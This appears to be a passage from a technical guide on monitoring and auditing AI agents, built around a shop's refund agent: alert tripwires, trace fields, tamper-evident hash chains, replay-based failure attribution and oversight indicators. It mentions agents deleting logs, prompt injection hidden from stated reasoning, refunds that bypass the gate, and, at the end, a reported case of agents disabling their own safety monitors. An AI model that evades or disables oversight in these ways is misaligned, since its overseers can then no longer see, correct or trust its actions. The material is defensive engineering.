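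*Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) then replayed 20 runs with different pauses between actions. With pauses of up to one second, the alarm came on and stayed on in every run. With pauses of a minute, the score faded faster than it rose and reached 0.7 in only one run. Modgil also timed a working agent, whose median pause was 1.53 seconds. The same tripwire could therefore sound constantly for a fast agent and stay silent for one that waits for human approval at each step.

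A cumulative sum that counts actions instead of seconds avoids this. Modgil's version adds 1 for each failed action, subtracts 0.1 for every action, and fires at 1.0. It fired on exactly the same actions at every speed. It is also very sensitive, since two failures in a row set it off. The shop's tripwire for stuck agents should count actions, but its tripwire for refunds should count hours, because the shop cares how much money leaves in a day.

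Model judges did poorly at deciding when somebody should intervene. Modgil tested them on every action in a 56-action run. GPT-5.4-mini flagged none. GPT-5.4 and a Claude model flagged some, but their answers matched one annotator's labels badly, with scores of at most 0.22 out of 1 in the final test. With identical settings, the Claude judge flagged 6 actions the first time and 13 the second. The GPT-5.4 tests on this single run cost almost $14.

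The labels were also unreliable. Three trained annotators used the same written instructions on the same run and flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions. No action was on all three lists. Their agreement on where to intervene was 0.047, on a scale where 0 is chance and 0.667 is a common minimum for tentative conclusions. The exact figure means little with one run and three people, but the low agreement helps explain why the judges did so much worse here than in StepShield, since there was hardly any agreed answer for them to find.

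Software can at least stop the repeated alerts. Modgil tested a trigger that fires when the frustration score rises past 0.7 and cannot fire again until the score drops below 0.5. It fired at most three times per run at every speed. In one live run it fired once, while the original alarm was on for 25 of 32 actions. The trigger is practical for grouping alerts by conversation, although its timing didn't match the annotators' choices any better. Because it doesn't fire again while the score remains high, the shop should keep each alert open until the score falls or somebody has looked at the run.

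## What an execution trace must record

By the time an engineer opens an alert about a refund, the order record and the shop's rules may have changed. The engineer can reconstruct the decision only from what the software recorded when the decision was made.

Agent logs often lack the facts needed to check safety rules. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a study that ran existing agent logs through a monitor that checks rules about the order of events. The logs rarely contained approvals and never contained times. The monitor caught most attacks, but it also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs because the logs didn't show whether anyone had approved a risky action.

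### The fields

| Field | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Exact model input and output | What did the model read, and what did it propose? |
| Model and prompt version | Did the problem start with a new model or new instructions? |
| Tool call and raw result | What did the agent request, and what came back? |
| State read by the gate | Which facts did the gate use? |
| Rule version and verdict | Which rules were in force, and did the call pass them? |
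| Approvals | Who approved which action, and how often has the agent used that approval? |
| Time | In what order did things happen, and how far apart? |
| Parent run | Which conversation or agent started this run? |

The harness has to copy the state that the gate read, because the numbers in the order record will soon change. It also has to count how many times the agent uses each approval. Shah and Kathrotia cite work showing that an agent can act on the same approval several times when it retries a task or resumes after a crash.

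Suppose the customer whose second $150 refund the gate blocked accepts the remaining $50. The harness could write these two records, with identifiers and hashes shortened:

```
{ "seq": 48211, "time": "2026-10-07T14:03:22.418Z",
  "trace_id": "7c1e", "span_id": "a94f", "parent_span_id": "03bd",
  "event": "gate_decision",
  "model": "model-x-2026-08-14", "prompt_version": "refunds-v14",
  "input_hash": "5be0", "output_hash": "91aa",
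  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": { "order": "A1043", "amount": 50 },
  "state_read": { "paid": 200, "refunded": 150,
                  "identity_checked": "2026-10-07T13:52:07Z",
                  "refunds_past_hour": 31 },
  "rules_version": "v7", "verdict": "allow", "approval": null,
  "previous_hash": "c27d" }

{ "seq": 48212, "time": "2026-10-07T14:03:23.106Z",
  "trace_id": "7c1e", "span_id": "a94f", "parent_span_id": "03bd",
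  "event": "tool_result",
  "result": { "status": "success", "confirmation": "R88120" },
  "ledger_after": { "refunded": 200 },
  "previous_hash": "e6b3" }
```

The harness writes one record before it releases the call and a second after the call returns. If the harness crashes in between, the unmatched first record marks a refund whose outcome someone has to look up in the ledger. If the harness wrote only after the call, the same crash could leave a refund with no record.

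The model's input and output are too long for these records, so the harness keeps them in a separate store and records only their hashes. A hash is a short value computed from data. Any change to the data gives a different hash, so an engineer can check that the stored text is the original.

### Spans and trace identifiers

Most tracing software organizes its records as spans. A span describes one operation, with its start and end times, its own identifier and the identifier of the operation that started it, called its parent. All the spans of one run share a trace identifier. The refund run would look like this:

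```
invoke_agent refund_agent         span 03bd
├─ chat                           span 51c8   (model proposes a lookup)
├─ execute_tool look_up_order     span 6e02
├─ chat                           span 8d17   (model proposes a refund)
└─ execute_tool issue_refund      span a94f
```

Trace identifiers don't connect separate conversations. The first $150 refund on this order belongs to a different trace, so the order number needs its own searchable field.

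### OpenTelemetry's conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common names and formats for such records, so that tools from different companies can read them. Its conventions for generative AI cover model calls, tool calls and agent runs. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires only two AI-specific fields in every case, the operation and the model's provider. It recommends others, such as token counts and the name of the model that answered, which can differ from the one the harness requested. The messages, system instructions and tool definitions are opt-in, so a team that installs standard tracing and keeps the default settings may have no copy of what the model read.

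OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds the agent's name, identifier and version. OpenTelemetry also has standard names for a tool call's identifier and arguments. The shop can add its own fields for the gate's state, rules and verdict.

The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions are not yet stable. According to Greptime (2026), every release from 1.37 to 1.41 changed them, and version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider. Libraries built on version 1.36 or earlier are supposed to keep the old names by default, so two libraries in the same harness can use different names for the same field. A search for one name then misses records that use the other, unless the team translates the names as records arrive. In June 2026, the project moved the conventions to a separate repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they still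 had "Development" status there and no official release as of August 21.

### Writing the record where the agent can't reach it

An agent that can edit its own trace can destroy evidence, even by accident. For example, a coding agent might delete old log files to free disk space. The harness should therefore keep the trace in an append-only store and, like the gate, out of reach of the agent's tools.

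The harness itself must also record where each piece of text came from. In the study of existing logs, planting one line of text made a simple source check miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Linking each tool result to the call that produced it fixed this.

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) describes a recording system for cases where agents, or even some of the logging software, may be hiding evidence. Components called witnesses record model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and delegation to another agent. The witnesses are not agents, and the text they record can't steer them. HANSARD is a design, and nobody has shown that a busy production system could handle the overhead.

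Each witness chains its records. If H is the hash function, the hash of record n is

hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Suppose someone changes a $150 refund in record 102 to $50. The hash of record 102 no longer matches the one stored in record 103. To hide the change, they would have to recompute the hash of record 102 and of every record after it.

Someone with full control of the store could change records undetected. Shah and Kathrotia, who also use hash chains, exclude that case from their design. In HANSARD, the witnesses continuously publish summary hashes to a separate append-only log. Anyone can then detect changes to the records those hashes cover, but not yet to records written since the last publication.

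Chaining proves only that nobody altered a record later. It cannot prove that the record was true, or that software recorded every event. In this log, the third event is missing:

| Sequence number | Event | Stored hash of the record before |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | Order lookup | Matches |
| 102 | Refund of $40 | Matches |
| 104 | Order lookup | Matches record 102 |

If record 103 never reaches the log, the logging software links record 104 to record 102, and every hash still matches. The jump from 102 to 104 reveals the loss, but only if the witness assigns each number when it sees the event. If the log assigned numbers as it stored records, the missing event would have no number and leave no gap.

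HANSARD raises an alarm when the next record arrives with the wrong number. If the witness crashes and no more records arrive, the alarm never goes off. The shop can detect such a crash by having each witness write an empty record every minute and treating a missing record as a fault.

Sequence numbers can't reveal an action that no witness recorded, such as a refund through an unmonitored connection to the payment system. The nightly comparison with the payment provider's ledger can find such refunds. If the dishonest party controls the recording software, it can number its false records correctly. Sardianos and colleagues concede that no design can prevent this within one organization. They rely on conflicting records kept by other organizations to expose the false ones.

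These protections still seem uncommon. *From Agent Traces to Trust* reviewed 71 works and found little reporting of tamper-evident traces.

### Recording what the harness changes

A log can contain every tool call and still lack the cause of a failure. Suppose a customer writes early in a long conversation, "Refund the mug, but don't cancel the rest of the order." The harness later replaces the older messages with a summary that omits the second half of the request, and the agent cancels the order. The log shows the cancellation but not the omission from the summary.

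Shah and Kathrotia's state-transfer architecture addresses this by having the harness write a hash-chained record whenever it moves information between four stores:

- the working context, which is what the model currently reads
- the session history, which is the full transcript of the run
- the environment, such as files, databases and payment systems
- persistent memory, which holds notes for later runs

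They identify eight kinds of transfer:

| Transfer | What happens | What the harness records |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A tool result enters the context | Its source, hash, trust and sensitivity labels, and the call that produced it |
| Context assembly | Rule files, tool descriptions and old notes enter the context | Hashes of each, which notes it admitted, and which written rules have a matching control in software |
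| Compaction | A summary or placeholder replaces older messages | Which identifiers and user constraints it kept or dropped, with a pointer to the full transcript |
| Memory write | The harness saves a note for later runs | The note's source, its writer, its trust label and the result of any check |
| Consolidation | The harness merges saved notes | The source notes, their trust labels, and any notes it replaced or revoked |
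| Action | A tool call changes the environment | Tool, arguments, sources of the inputs, approval, number of uses and time |
| Rollback | The harness restores an earlier state | Which saved states it restored, and which effects had already happened |
| Delegation | Another agent receives a task | The task, the permissions passed on and the result returned |

Several of these transfers can lose or distort information. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which compaction preserved an average of only 17% of users' constraints. In another test, for 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system, consolidation kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use.

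After a rollback, even an exact copy of the model's input can be an incomplete record of what affected its decision. A model server often keeps earlier computations in a cache to avoid repeating them. In one cited audit, computations left over from an abandoned attempt changed a later decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the abandoned text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia therefore record the cache's identifier, or a flag if the provider hides it.

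They tested the architecture on 120 harmless runs and 120 runs with planted faults, such as a dropped constraint or an approval reused after a rollback:

| Contents of the trace | Faulty runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, coded checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
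| Transfer records, coded and model checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The test favors the new architecture because Shah and Kathrotia planted faults in the transfers it records, and the other two formats have no fields for some of the relevant facts. The results therefore show that the new records contain enough information to find these faults, but not how common they are in production. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that the system still needs testing on live agents.

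Removing the links between each piece of text and its sources reduced the share of faulty steps identified from 98.3% to 48.3%. Removing the approval and cache fields reduced it to 65.0%, and removing the comparisons of text before and after a rewrite reduced it to 83.3%. These figures depend on the mix of faults, which was 20 runs for each of six kinds.

A team with an existing harness can add trace records in stages. Shah and Kathrotia suggest starting with actions and approvals, then adding source labels, rewrites and rollback. The refund agent has no persistent memory and doesn't delegate, so its trace can omit memory writes, consolidation and delegation.

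### Why stated reasoning doesn't prove a cause

A trace may also include reasoning that the model wrote before it acted. If the refund agent wrote, "The photo shows a broken mug, so I will refund $40," the trace proves that the model produced those words before the call, but not that the photo caused the refund. The model may instead have followed an instruction planted in the customer's message without mentioning it in its reasoning.

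Sardianos and colleagues cite research showing that models' explanations don't reliably match what determined their behavior, and that the problem gets worse when models are under pressure to satisfy a monitor. Their system records an agent's explanation as part of its output but never counts it as evidence of a cause. In their scheme, an intact and complete log supports only a description of what happened. A claim about the cause also requires re-running the trace without the suspected influence to see whether the harm still occurs. Engineers can still use the stated reasoning to help decide what to test first.

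### What the records cost

In Shah and Kathrotia's test, an action record averaged 711 bytes and an observation record 421 bytes. Writing a record and running its coded checks typically took between 12.5 and 81.6 microseconds, which is negligible next to a model call.

For the shop's 100,000 daily tool calls, the table assumes one model call each, 8,000 tokens of input of which 500 are new, and four bytes per token:

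| What the shop keeps | Per call | Per day | Over 183 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action and observation records | 1,132 bytes | 113 MB | 21 GB |
| New text, stored once | 2 KB | 200 MB | 37 GB |
| The full input to every model call | 32 KB | 3.2 GB | 586 GB |

The full inputs take 16 times as much space as the new text because the harness resends the whole conversation at each step. Storing each message once avoids this, as long as the record also lists which messages went into each input, and in what order.

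Even 586 GB would fit on one ordinary disk, so storage is cheap for a shop of this size. Analysis is likely to cost more, though Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic reduced the computing overhead of one of its safety classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a full check only on what the light check flagged. They argue that for a bank, the cost of keeping and processing a record of every model call, reasoning step and tool call "becomes impractical," but they give no figures.

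Recording agents that work from screenshots takes more storage. Shah and Kathrotia estimate hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes per thousand transfers. At 100,000 transfers a day, that would be tens to hundreds of gigabytes daily.

### Sampling

Network engineers limit the volume of their logs by recording only a sample, such as one packet in a thousand. At that rate, the shop would keep 100 of its 100,000 daily calls. If ten of the 100,000 were bad, the sample would include a bad one about once every 100 days. Such a sample is enough to measure typical delays, but it will almost never contain the refund that an engineer needs to explain.

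Srikumar and Nguyen recommend recording more where the stakes are higher. At 30 refunds an hour, the shop issues about 720 a day. It can keep the full text of every conversation with a refund, a blocked call, an error or an alert, and keep the text of a sample of the rest. Software can't select the conversations to keep in full when they start, because any of these events could happen later.

The shop should still keep the small record of every event and sample only the text. If it discarded whole records, each discarded record would leave a gap in the sequence numbers.

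### Privacy and retention

A full trace also contains customers' private messages, and OpenTelemetry warns that the message fields are likely to contain personal data. Srikumar and Nguyen want any shared format to specify from the start what software logs, who can read the logs and how long they are kept.

Shah and Kathrotia keep full text in an encrypted or access-controlled store and suggest keyed hashes for identifiers in the log. An ordinary hash of an email address gives little protection, because anyone who can read the log can hash a list of likely addresses and look for matches. Computing a keyed hash requires a secret key, so people without the key can't test addresses this way.

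The two stores can have different retention periods. The chain covers only the hash of each message, so it will still verify after the shop deletes the message. HANSARD likewise keeps the hashes for years and the content for less time. But an engineer can no longer re-run the conversation once the text is deleted.

### The EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as quoted in AgenticRail's *EU AI Act August 2026*, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The quoted text doesn't require records to be signed or written before each action, although AgenticRail, a vendor, claims that only such records comply. According to Sardianos and colleagues, Article 26(6) requires organizations to keep logs for at least six months. Sardianos and colleagues consider this short because intruders can stay hidden and lawsuits can continue for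 longer.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The European Union's amended timetable has two start dates:

- December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring
- August 2, 2028, for high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws

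The duties apply to a system put on the market before they take effect only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A refund agent is probably not high-risk under the Act, but an agent that decides who gets consumer credit probably is.

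## Replaying a trace to explain a failure or test a rule

An engineer who has a complete trace can run it again in three ways, depending on the question.

| Kind of replay | What runs again | What comes from the trace | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The harness's code | All model outputs and tool results | Why the harness and the gate acted as they did |
| Counterfactual | The model, from one changed step onward | Everything before that step | Whether changing the step would have changed the outcome |
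| Rule | A new invariant or tripwire | The recorded calls and the state at the time | What the rule would have caught, and what it would have wrongly stopped |

The duplicated $40 mug refund from the ledger check illustrates all three. Its trace contains four choices by the model: it looked up the order, proposed the refund, proposed it again after the timeout, and told the customer it had refunded $40.

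### Faithful replay

The engineer starts the harness with the code, settings and rules it had during the original run. Whenever the harness requests a model output, a tool result, a ledger reading or the time, the replay software checks the request against the next one in the trace and returns the recorded answer. The replay therefore doesn't run a model or move any money. The engineer can pause it at any point and inspect what the harness was doing.

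For the duplicated refund, this shows that the gate followed its rules both times. Counting the unfinished refund as pending would not have helped, because $80 is still less than the customer paid. The shop had no rule against resending a refund while the outcome of the first was unknown.

Faithful replay can't explain why the model sent the refund again, because it only repeats the recorded choice. It is also of limited use for testing a fix. Suppose the engineer adds the missing rule. The replay runs as before until the model proposes the second refund. The gate now blocks that call and returns a reason, but the trace contains no response to that reason, so a live model has to take over.

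### Why a live model may choose differently

A live model may not repeat its recorded choice, even from the same input. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks among them. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services still give varying answers at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token and the output should never vary.

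Part of the reason is that computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change a sum. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001.

The order changes because servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and batch size can affect how the server groups its additions. Willison (2025), in *11th September 2025*, quotes the lab's conclusion that answers vary mainly because batch size varies with server load. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the run then follows from different text.

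Anyone who runs an open-weight model can use software that keeps the calculation the same for every batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this slows inference by 34.35% on average, compared with 61.5% for the lab's own version. Customers of a hosted model usually can't change how the server calculates, so they have to measure the variation instead.

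Much of that variation is harmless. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, treat two results as equivalent if they agree on the properties that later steps use:

y ≡ y′ if and only if π(y) = π(y′)

Here π selects those properties. For the refund agent, they would be the tool, the order number and the amount, but not the wording of the model's message.

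### Changing one step and running on

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a tool of the same name for finding the step that caused a failure. The tool measures how faithfully the model repeats its recorded actions, rather than assuming it will, and reports the result as an action-match rate. In Shah's experience, a local model that handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed repeats a run exactly.

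To test a step, the tool rebuilds the exact input that the model had before it. It then makes one of five changes:

- have the same model choose the action again
- force a different action
- replace the tool's result
- edit the conversation history
- switch to another model from that step on

The agent then continues live in many separate runs. Because the runs differ, the tool reports the share that end badly, with a confidence interval, and compares that share with the recorded outcome.

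Suppose the engineer applies the first change to the duplicated refund, with 20 runs for each step and a simulated payment system that always processes the first refund late. These figures are invented:

| Step that the model chooses again | Runs that end in a duplicate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | 12 of 20 | 39–78% |
| First refund | 14 of 20 | 48–85% |
| Second refund | 13 of 20 | 43–82% |
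| Closing message | 20 of 20 | 84–100% |

The order lookup was harmless, but choosing it again seems to prevent 8 of the 20 duplicates because every later step also runs again, including the decision to resend. Shah solves this by finding the point of commitment, the latest step where a new choice still changes the outcome by more than chance. In the table, that is the second refund.

The engineer can then try a fix by replacing the bare error that the model read after the timeout. The new message states that the refund may still go through and that the agent must not resend it. If duplicates fall from 13 in 20 to 2 in 20, the new message probably helps.

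Testing one step at a time double-counts failures that need two mistakes. Shah tested this on an artificial three-step run that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The figures imply that each of those steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redone. Redoing the run from the first of them lowers the failure rate from 100% to 9%, an effect of 0.91. Redoing it from the second lowers the rate to 30%, an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, more than the 1.00 that would account for the whole failure.

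Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit properly. The tool starts with every step free to vary, fixes the steps one by one at their recorded actions, and measures how much each one raises the failure rate. It then averages over different orders. In the artificial run, fixing one of the two steps first raises the rate from 9% to 30%, and fixing it second raises it from 30% to 100%:

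(0.21 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.455 for each step

Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, and about zero for the third step, which had no influence. This shows that the method recovers known answers in small artificial systems. Shah doesn't report its accuracy on real agent failures.

### Repairing a failure or just getting lucky

If an agent succeeds on a second attempt, the fix may have worked, or the model may simply have made a luckier choice. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, built a system called SymTrace to separate the two. It first takes a snapshot of a run, which they call a replay bundle:

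S = ⟨T, s₀, c, G, O, R⟩

T is the task, s₀ is the starting state and c is the configuration. G is a graph of the dependencies between events, O is the order in which the events happened, and R contains every model and tool request with its result.

To replay the run, SymTrace restarts the agent software and returns recorded results up to a chosen step. It checks the position and content of each request against the recording and stops at the first mismatch instead of searching for a later record that might fit. At the chosen step, it adds repair instructions to the model's input, and the run continues live from there.

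Luan and colleagues collected 536 failed runs of web tasks from three multi-agent systems, all using the same model at temperature 0. Restarting a task from scratch reproduced the original failure 67.97% of the time. SymTrace, which replays recorded events and runs the rest of the task live, reproduced it 80.78% of the time. The replayed part always matched the original exactly, but in 71% of cases it contained only two or three events, so most of the run was still live. SymTrace's advantage was about 10 percentage points in those cases and 26 points when it could reuse at least nine events.

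They then compared ways of repairing the failures:

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Add instructions at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| Add instructions at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Rerun with advice from a critic model | 3 | 3.73% |
| Rerun after the agents reflect on the failure | 3 | 4.29% |
| Rerun with no advice | 3 | 6.90% |
| Add instructions at a step with visible symptoms | 1 | 20.15% |

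The advice did not improve the reruns, which suggests that most of their successes were luck. In one "repaired" case, the agent was supposed to find out how often it snows in Chicago on New Year's Eve, but it never found the data, guessed 30%, and happened to be right. Chance could also turn a success into a failure. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 attempts failed.

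The method in the last row chose a better step and gave more specific instructions, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The method still failed to repair four out of five runs.

### Keeping replays away from real money

A live replay of the refund agent could issue real refunds, so it must use simulated tools and have no working payment credentials. The simulation also has to keep track of changes because, as Luan and colleagues note, returning a recorded "success" for a write doesn't recreate the written object. If the simulated refund tool reports a timeout but never updates the simulated ledger, the duplicate refund cannot occur and any fix will seem to work.

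Recorded results also stop being useful when the repaired agent makes a request that the original agent didn't. For example, it might ask the payment provider for the status of the first refund. The trace contains no answer to that request, and the next recorded result answers a different one, so the replay must either stop or switch to a simulator that can answer new requests.

Teams mostly have to build replay support themselves. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) find that testing frameworks offer little support for replaying agents. They call for reusable simulated tools and for tests that judge repeated runs as a group. Shah's demonstrations use only simulated tools and do not cover real side effects.

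### Finding the step to change

Testing every step of a long run is expensive, so engineers want to know where to start. The Who&When benchmark measures how well software can find the responsible step in 184 failed runs by teams of agents. People built the teams by hand for 58 of the runs, and software generated them for the other 126. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) defines the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed.

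The best early method found it about 14% of the time, according to Shah. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) gives the early results separately for the two groups. The table compares them with newer methods, including the "adaptive influence graph" from *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026).

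| Method | Generated teams | Hand-built teams |
|---|---|---|
| Always name the first step, or the last, whichever scores higher | 16% | 12% |
| Best early results | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 reading the raw log | 46.4% | 22.4% |
| Liao and colleagues, with GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Bakish and colleagues, with Claude Opus 5 | 55.2% | 29.3% |

The best results so far therefore appear to be 55.2% and 32.8%. On the hand-built teams, the best result is ahead by two runs out of 58. But an engineer doesn't always need the exact step, and on the generated teams Bakish and colleagues came within three steps of it 84% of the time.

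Both leading methods trace errors backward through the run. Bakish and colleagues have one agent draw a graph of which steps reused earlier work, and another follow the graph back from the failure while checking the log. Liao and colleagues also look for loops, then ask a model, for each of up to four candidate steps, whether correcting it would have prevented the failure. That last check is only the model's prediction, since the run isn't repeated with the correction. The benchmark's labels have the same weakness. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) points out that people made them by reading logs, even though the definition calls for a counterfactual test.

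The task may be much easier for a single agent such as the shop's. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes single-agent runs from its tests on a newer version, Who&When Pro, because scores on them are already close to the maximum.

Many customer-service failures can't be traced to a responsible step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed airline and retail runs by a small Llama model. After each change to the database, they checked whether the correct actions could still produce the right result. A change made that impossible in only 66 runs (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent gave up too early, and by convention the benchmark labeled the step where it stopped as the responsible one. A rule that always named the last step, without reading the trace, therefore matched that label up to 96% of the time. The share of failures with a step that made success impossible depends heavily on the agent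 and the task. For GPT-4.1 on newer versions of such tasks, it was 63% in retail and 87% in telecom.

The fault may also lie outside the agent's choices. *CARE* (2026), which describes production customer-service agents, varies the model, the written procedure and the tools separately in replay where possible. If none of these tests isolates the cause, it leaves the cause labeled "unknown." This keeps the team from training a model to work around a broken tool.

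### Ranking steps without replaying them

Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, try to predict which steps a replay would identify. To create training data, they removed events from recorded runs, replayed the rest, and measured how much the result changed. They then trained a small statistical model on 13 features of each event, such as how many later events depend on it and how uncertain the agent seemed. The model ranks the events in a new trace in milliseconds, without replay.

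They tested it on 163,815 events in 37 families of traces. In families it had not trained on, its top five choices included 93% of the events with the largest effects, compared with 73% for a simpler model with the same features and 45% for five random choices.

These results may not carry over to the refund agent. Most of the traces came from converted question-answering, arithmetic, summarization and coding datasets, and the replays were deterministic. The training data also measures the effect of removing an event, which differs from the effect of correcting it. Removing the first refund would prevent the duplicate, but the customer was owed that refund. When Cha and colleagues trained a similar model on Who&When's labels, it found the exact step in 36.5% of runs by generated teams and 24.1% of runs by hand-built ones. The ranking is most useful for deciding which steps to replay first.

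### Testing a new rule on old traces

The shop now wants a rule against duplicate refunds. It can estimate the effect by running candidate rules over past traces, which is often called back-testing:

1. Choose a period, and use the ledger to identify the real duplicates in it.
2. For each recorded refund call, give the rule only what the gate could have known at that moment. Today's order record already includes later refunds.
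3. Record whether the rule would have allowed or blocked the call.
4. After the first block in a run, ignore the rest of that run, because the agent would have acted differently.
5. Count the duplicates stopped and the legitimate refunds stopped, and read the wrongly stopped cases.

Suppose a month of traces contains 21,600 refunds and 20 duplicates. The shop tests two rules, with these invented results:

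| Block a refund if the order already has one for the same amount and | Duplicates stopped | Legitimate refunds stopped |
|---|---|---|
| the earlier call was less than 24 hours ago | 18 | 45 |
| the earlier call's outcome is still unknown | 16 | 3 |

The first rule stops legitimate refunds to customers who received two broken $40 mugs. The second rule stops two fewer duplicates but only three legitimate refunds, so the shop would probably prefer it. Neither rule can stop the other two duplicates, because the network delivered a single call twice and the gate checked it only once. If the shop adjusts a rule after seeing these results, it should test the new version on a different month.

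Reading the cases that a rule wrongly stopped often shows how to improve it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) examined 22 runs in which its rules raised false alarms. In 15 of them, the user had approved a recipient in ordinary text that the rule did not use. In another, a rule against loops fired because the agent kept rereading a list while changing it.

Evidence on whether such tests improve a rule set is mixed. *Trace2Policy* (2026), which builds decision rules from records of expert behavior, describes a redesign that its developers adopted without a regression test and that lowered accuracy by 9 to 11 percentage points. But when they compared their rule-building process with and without an automatic regression check, the check made no difference to the accuracy of the chosen actions and made the case categories less accurate, so they turned it off.

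A back-test also can't show what the agent would do after a block, as Ray's live comparison showed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that, for policies that allocate work, past records omit requests the old system rejected and requests users never made because the system was slow. Similarly, the shop's traces don't show what customers and the agent would have done next if the old gate had allowed a blocked refund.

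The book's remedy is to follow replay with two live stages. In the shadow stage, the shop's new rule would check live refunds and log the results without blocking anything. In the canary stage, it would block refunds in a small share of conversations, so engineers can see how the agent and the customers respond.

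## Measuring whether oversight is working

A rule that passes its canary stage can still fail months later. Suppose a developer at the shop adds a second refund tool for gift cards and forgets to connect it to the gate. The gate's log will list only calls that obeyed the rules, because the new tool's calls never reach the gate. The shop can notice the gap only if it measures the oversight separately from the agent.

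### Seven indicators for the refund agent

Most indicators of oversight are ratios, and the denominator is usually the harder number to get. For gate coverage, the denominator has to come from the payment provider's ledger, as in the nightly reconciliation, because the gate's log omits any refund that bypassed the gate. The targets in this table are invented, and each covers 30 days.

| Indicator | Numerator | Denominator | Source of the denominator | Target |
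|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate coverage | Refunds that the gate allowed before they ran | All refunds | Payment provider's ledger | 99.9% |
| Trace completeness | Refunds with a full set of trace records | All refunds | Payment provider's ledger | 99.9% |
| Detection delay | Violations that raised an alert within 5 minutes | All confirmed violations, whoever found them | Alerts, audits, complaints and the nightly ledger comparison | 90% |
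| Alert precision | Alerts that turned out to be real | All alerts | Alert queue | 40% |
| Review delay | Held refunds that a person decided within 15 minutes | All held refunds, including those still waiting | Gate's log | 95% |
| Time to contain | Violations whose last harmful call came within 10 minutes of the first | All confirmed violations | Ledger and traces | 95% |
| Drill success | Drills in which the alert fired and the agent stopped | All drills started | A schedule kept by another team | 100% |

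Refunds need their own coverage figure. If the shop measured coverage over all 100,000 daily calls, a 99.9% target would permit 100 misses a day, and all of them could be refunds, about one in seven of the 720 the shop issues. Lookups that skip the gate matter too, because they can expose another customer's address. The order database's own access log can supply the denominator for lookup coverage.

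Large developers have also had gaps in coverage. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's earlier monitoring did not cover all training and inference runs that used tools. OpenAI has since expanded the monitoring and estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the runs it covers.

The shop measures an alert's delay from the call that broke the rule. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces concerning activity, so it could meet that target even if the monitoring took two hours to detect the activity. The shop also counts violations that never raised an alert, which StepShield's early intervention rate left out.

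OpenAI also limits how long a review may take. A likely violation of a critical security boundary triggers a page to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. The shop's 15-minute limit applies to held refunds, including those still awaiting review. An average over completed reviews would leave out a refund that had been in the queue since yesterday.

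If containment takes ten minutes, the agent issues about five refunds in that time at its normal pace, but the hourly cap would let it issue all 60, worth up to $12,000.

The 40% target for alert precision is low because a false alert takes up only a few minutes of the shop's time. It is also close to the 45% that grouping and a second check achieved in the earlier example.

In a drill, the shop plants a violation in a live test conversation and checks that the alert reaches a person and that the agent stops. Testing the two parts separately can mislead, because if alerts and stops each work 95% of the time, independently of each other, about one drill in ten will fail.

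### Heartbeats and independent counts

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had disabled or weakened their monitoring during internal coding jobs and that other agents had launched software with monitoring off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

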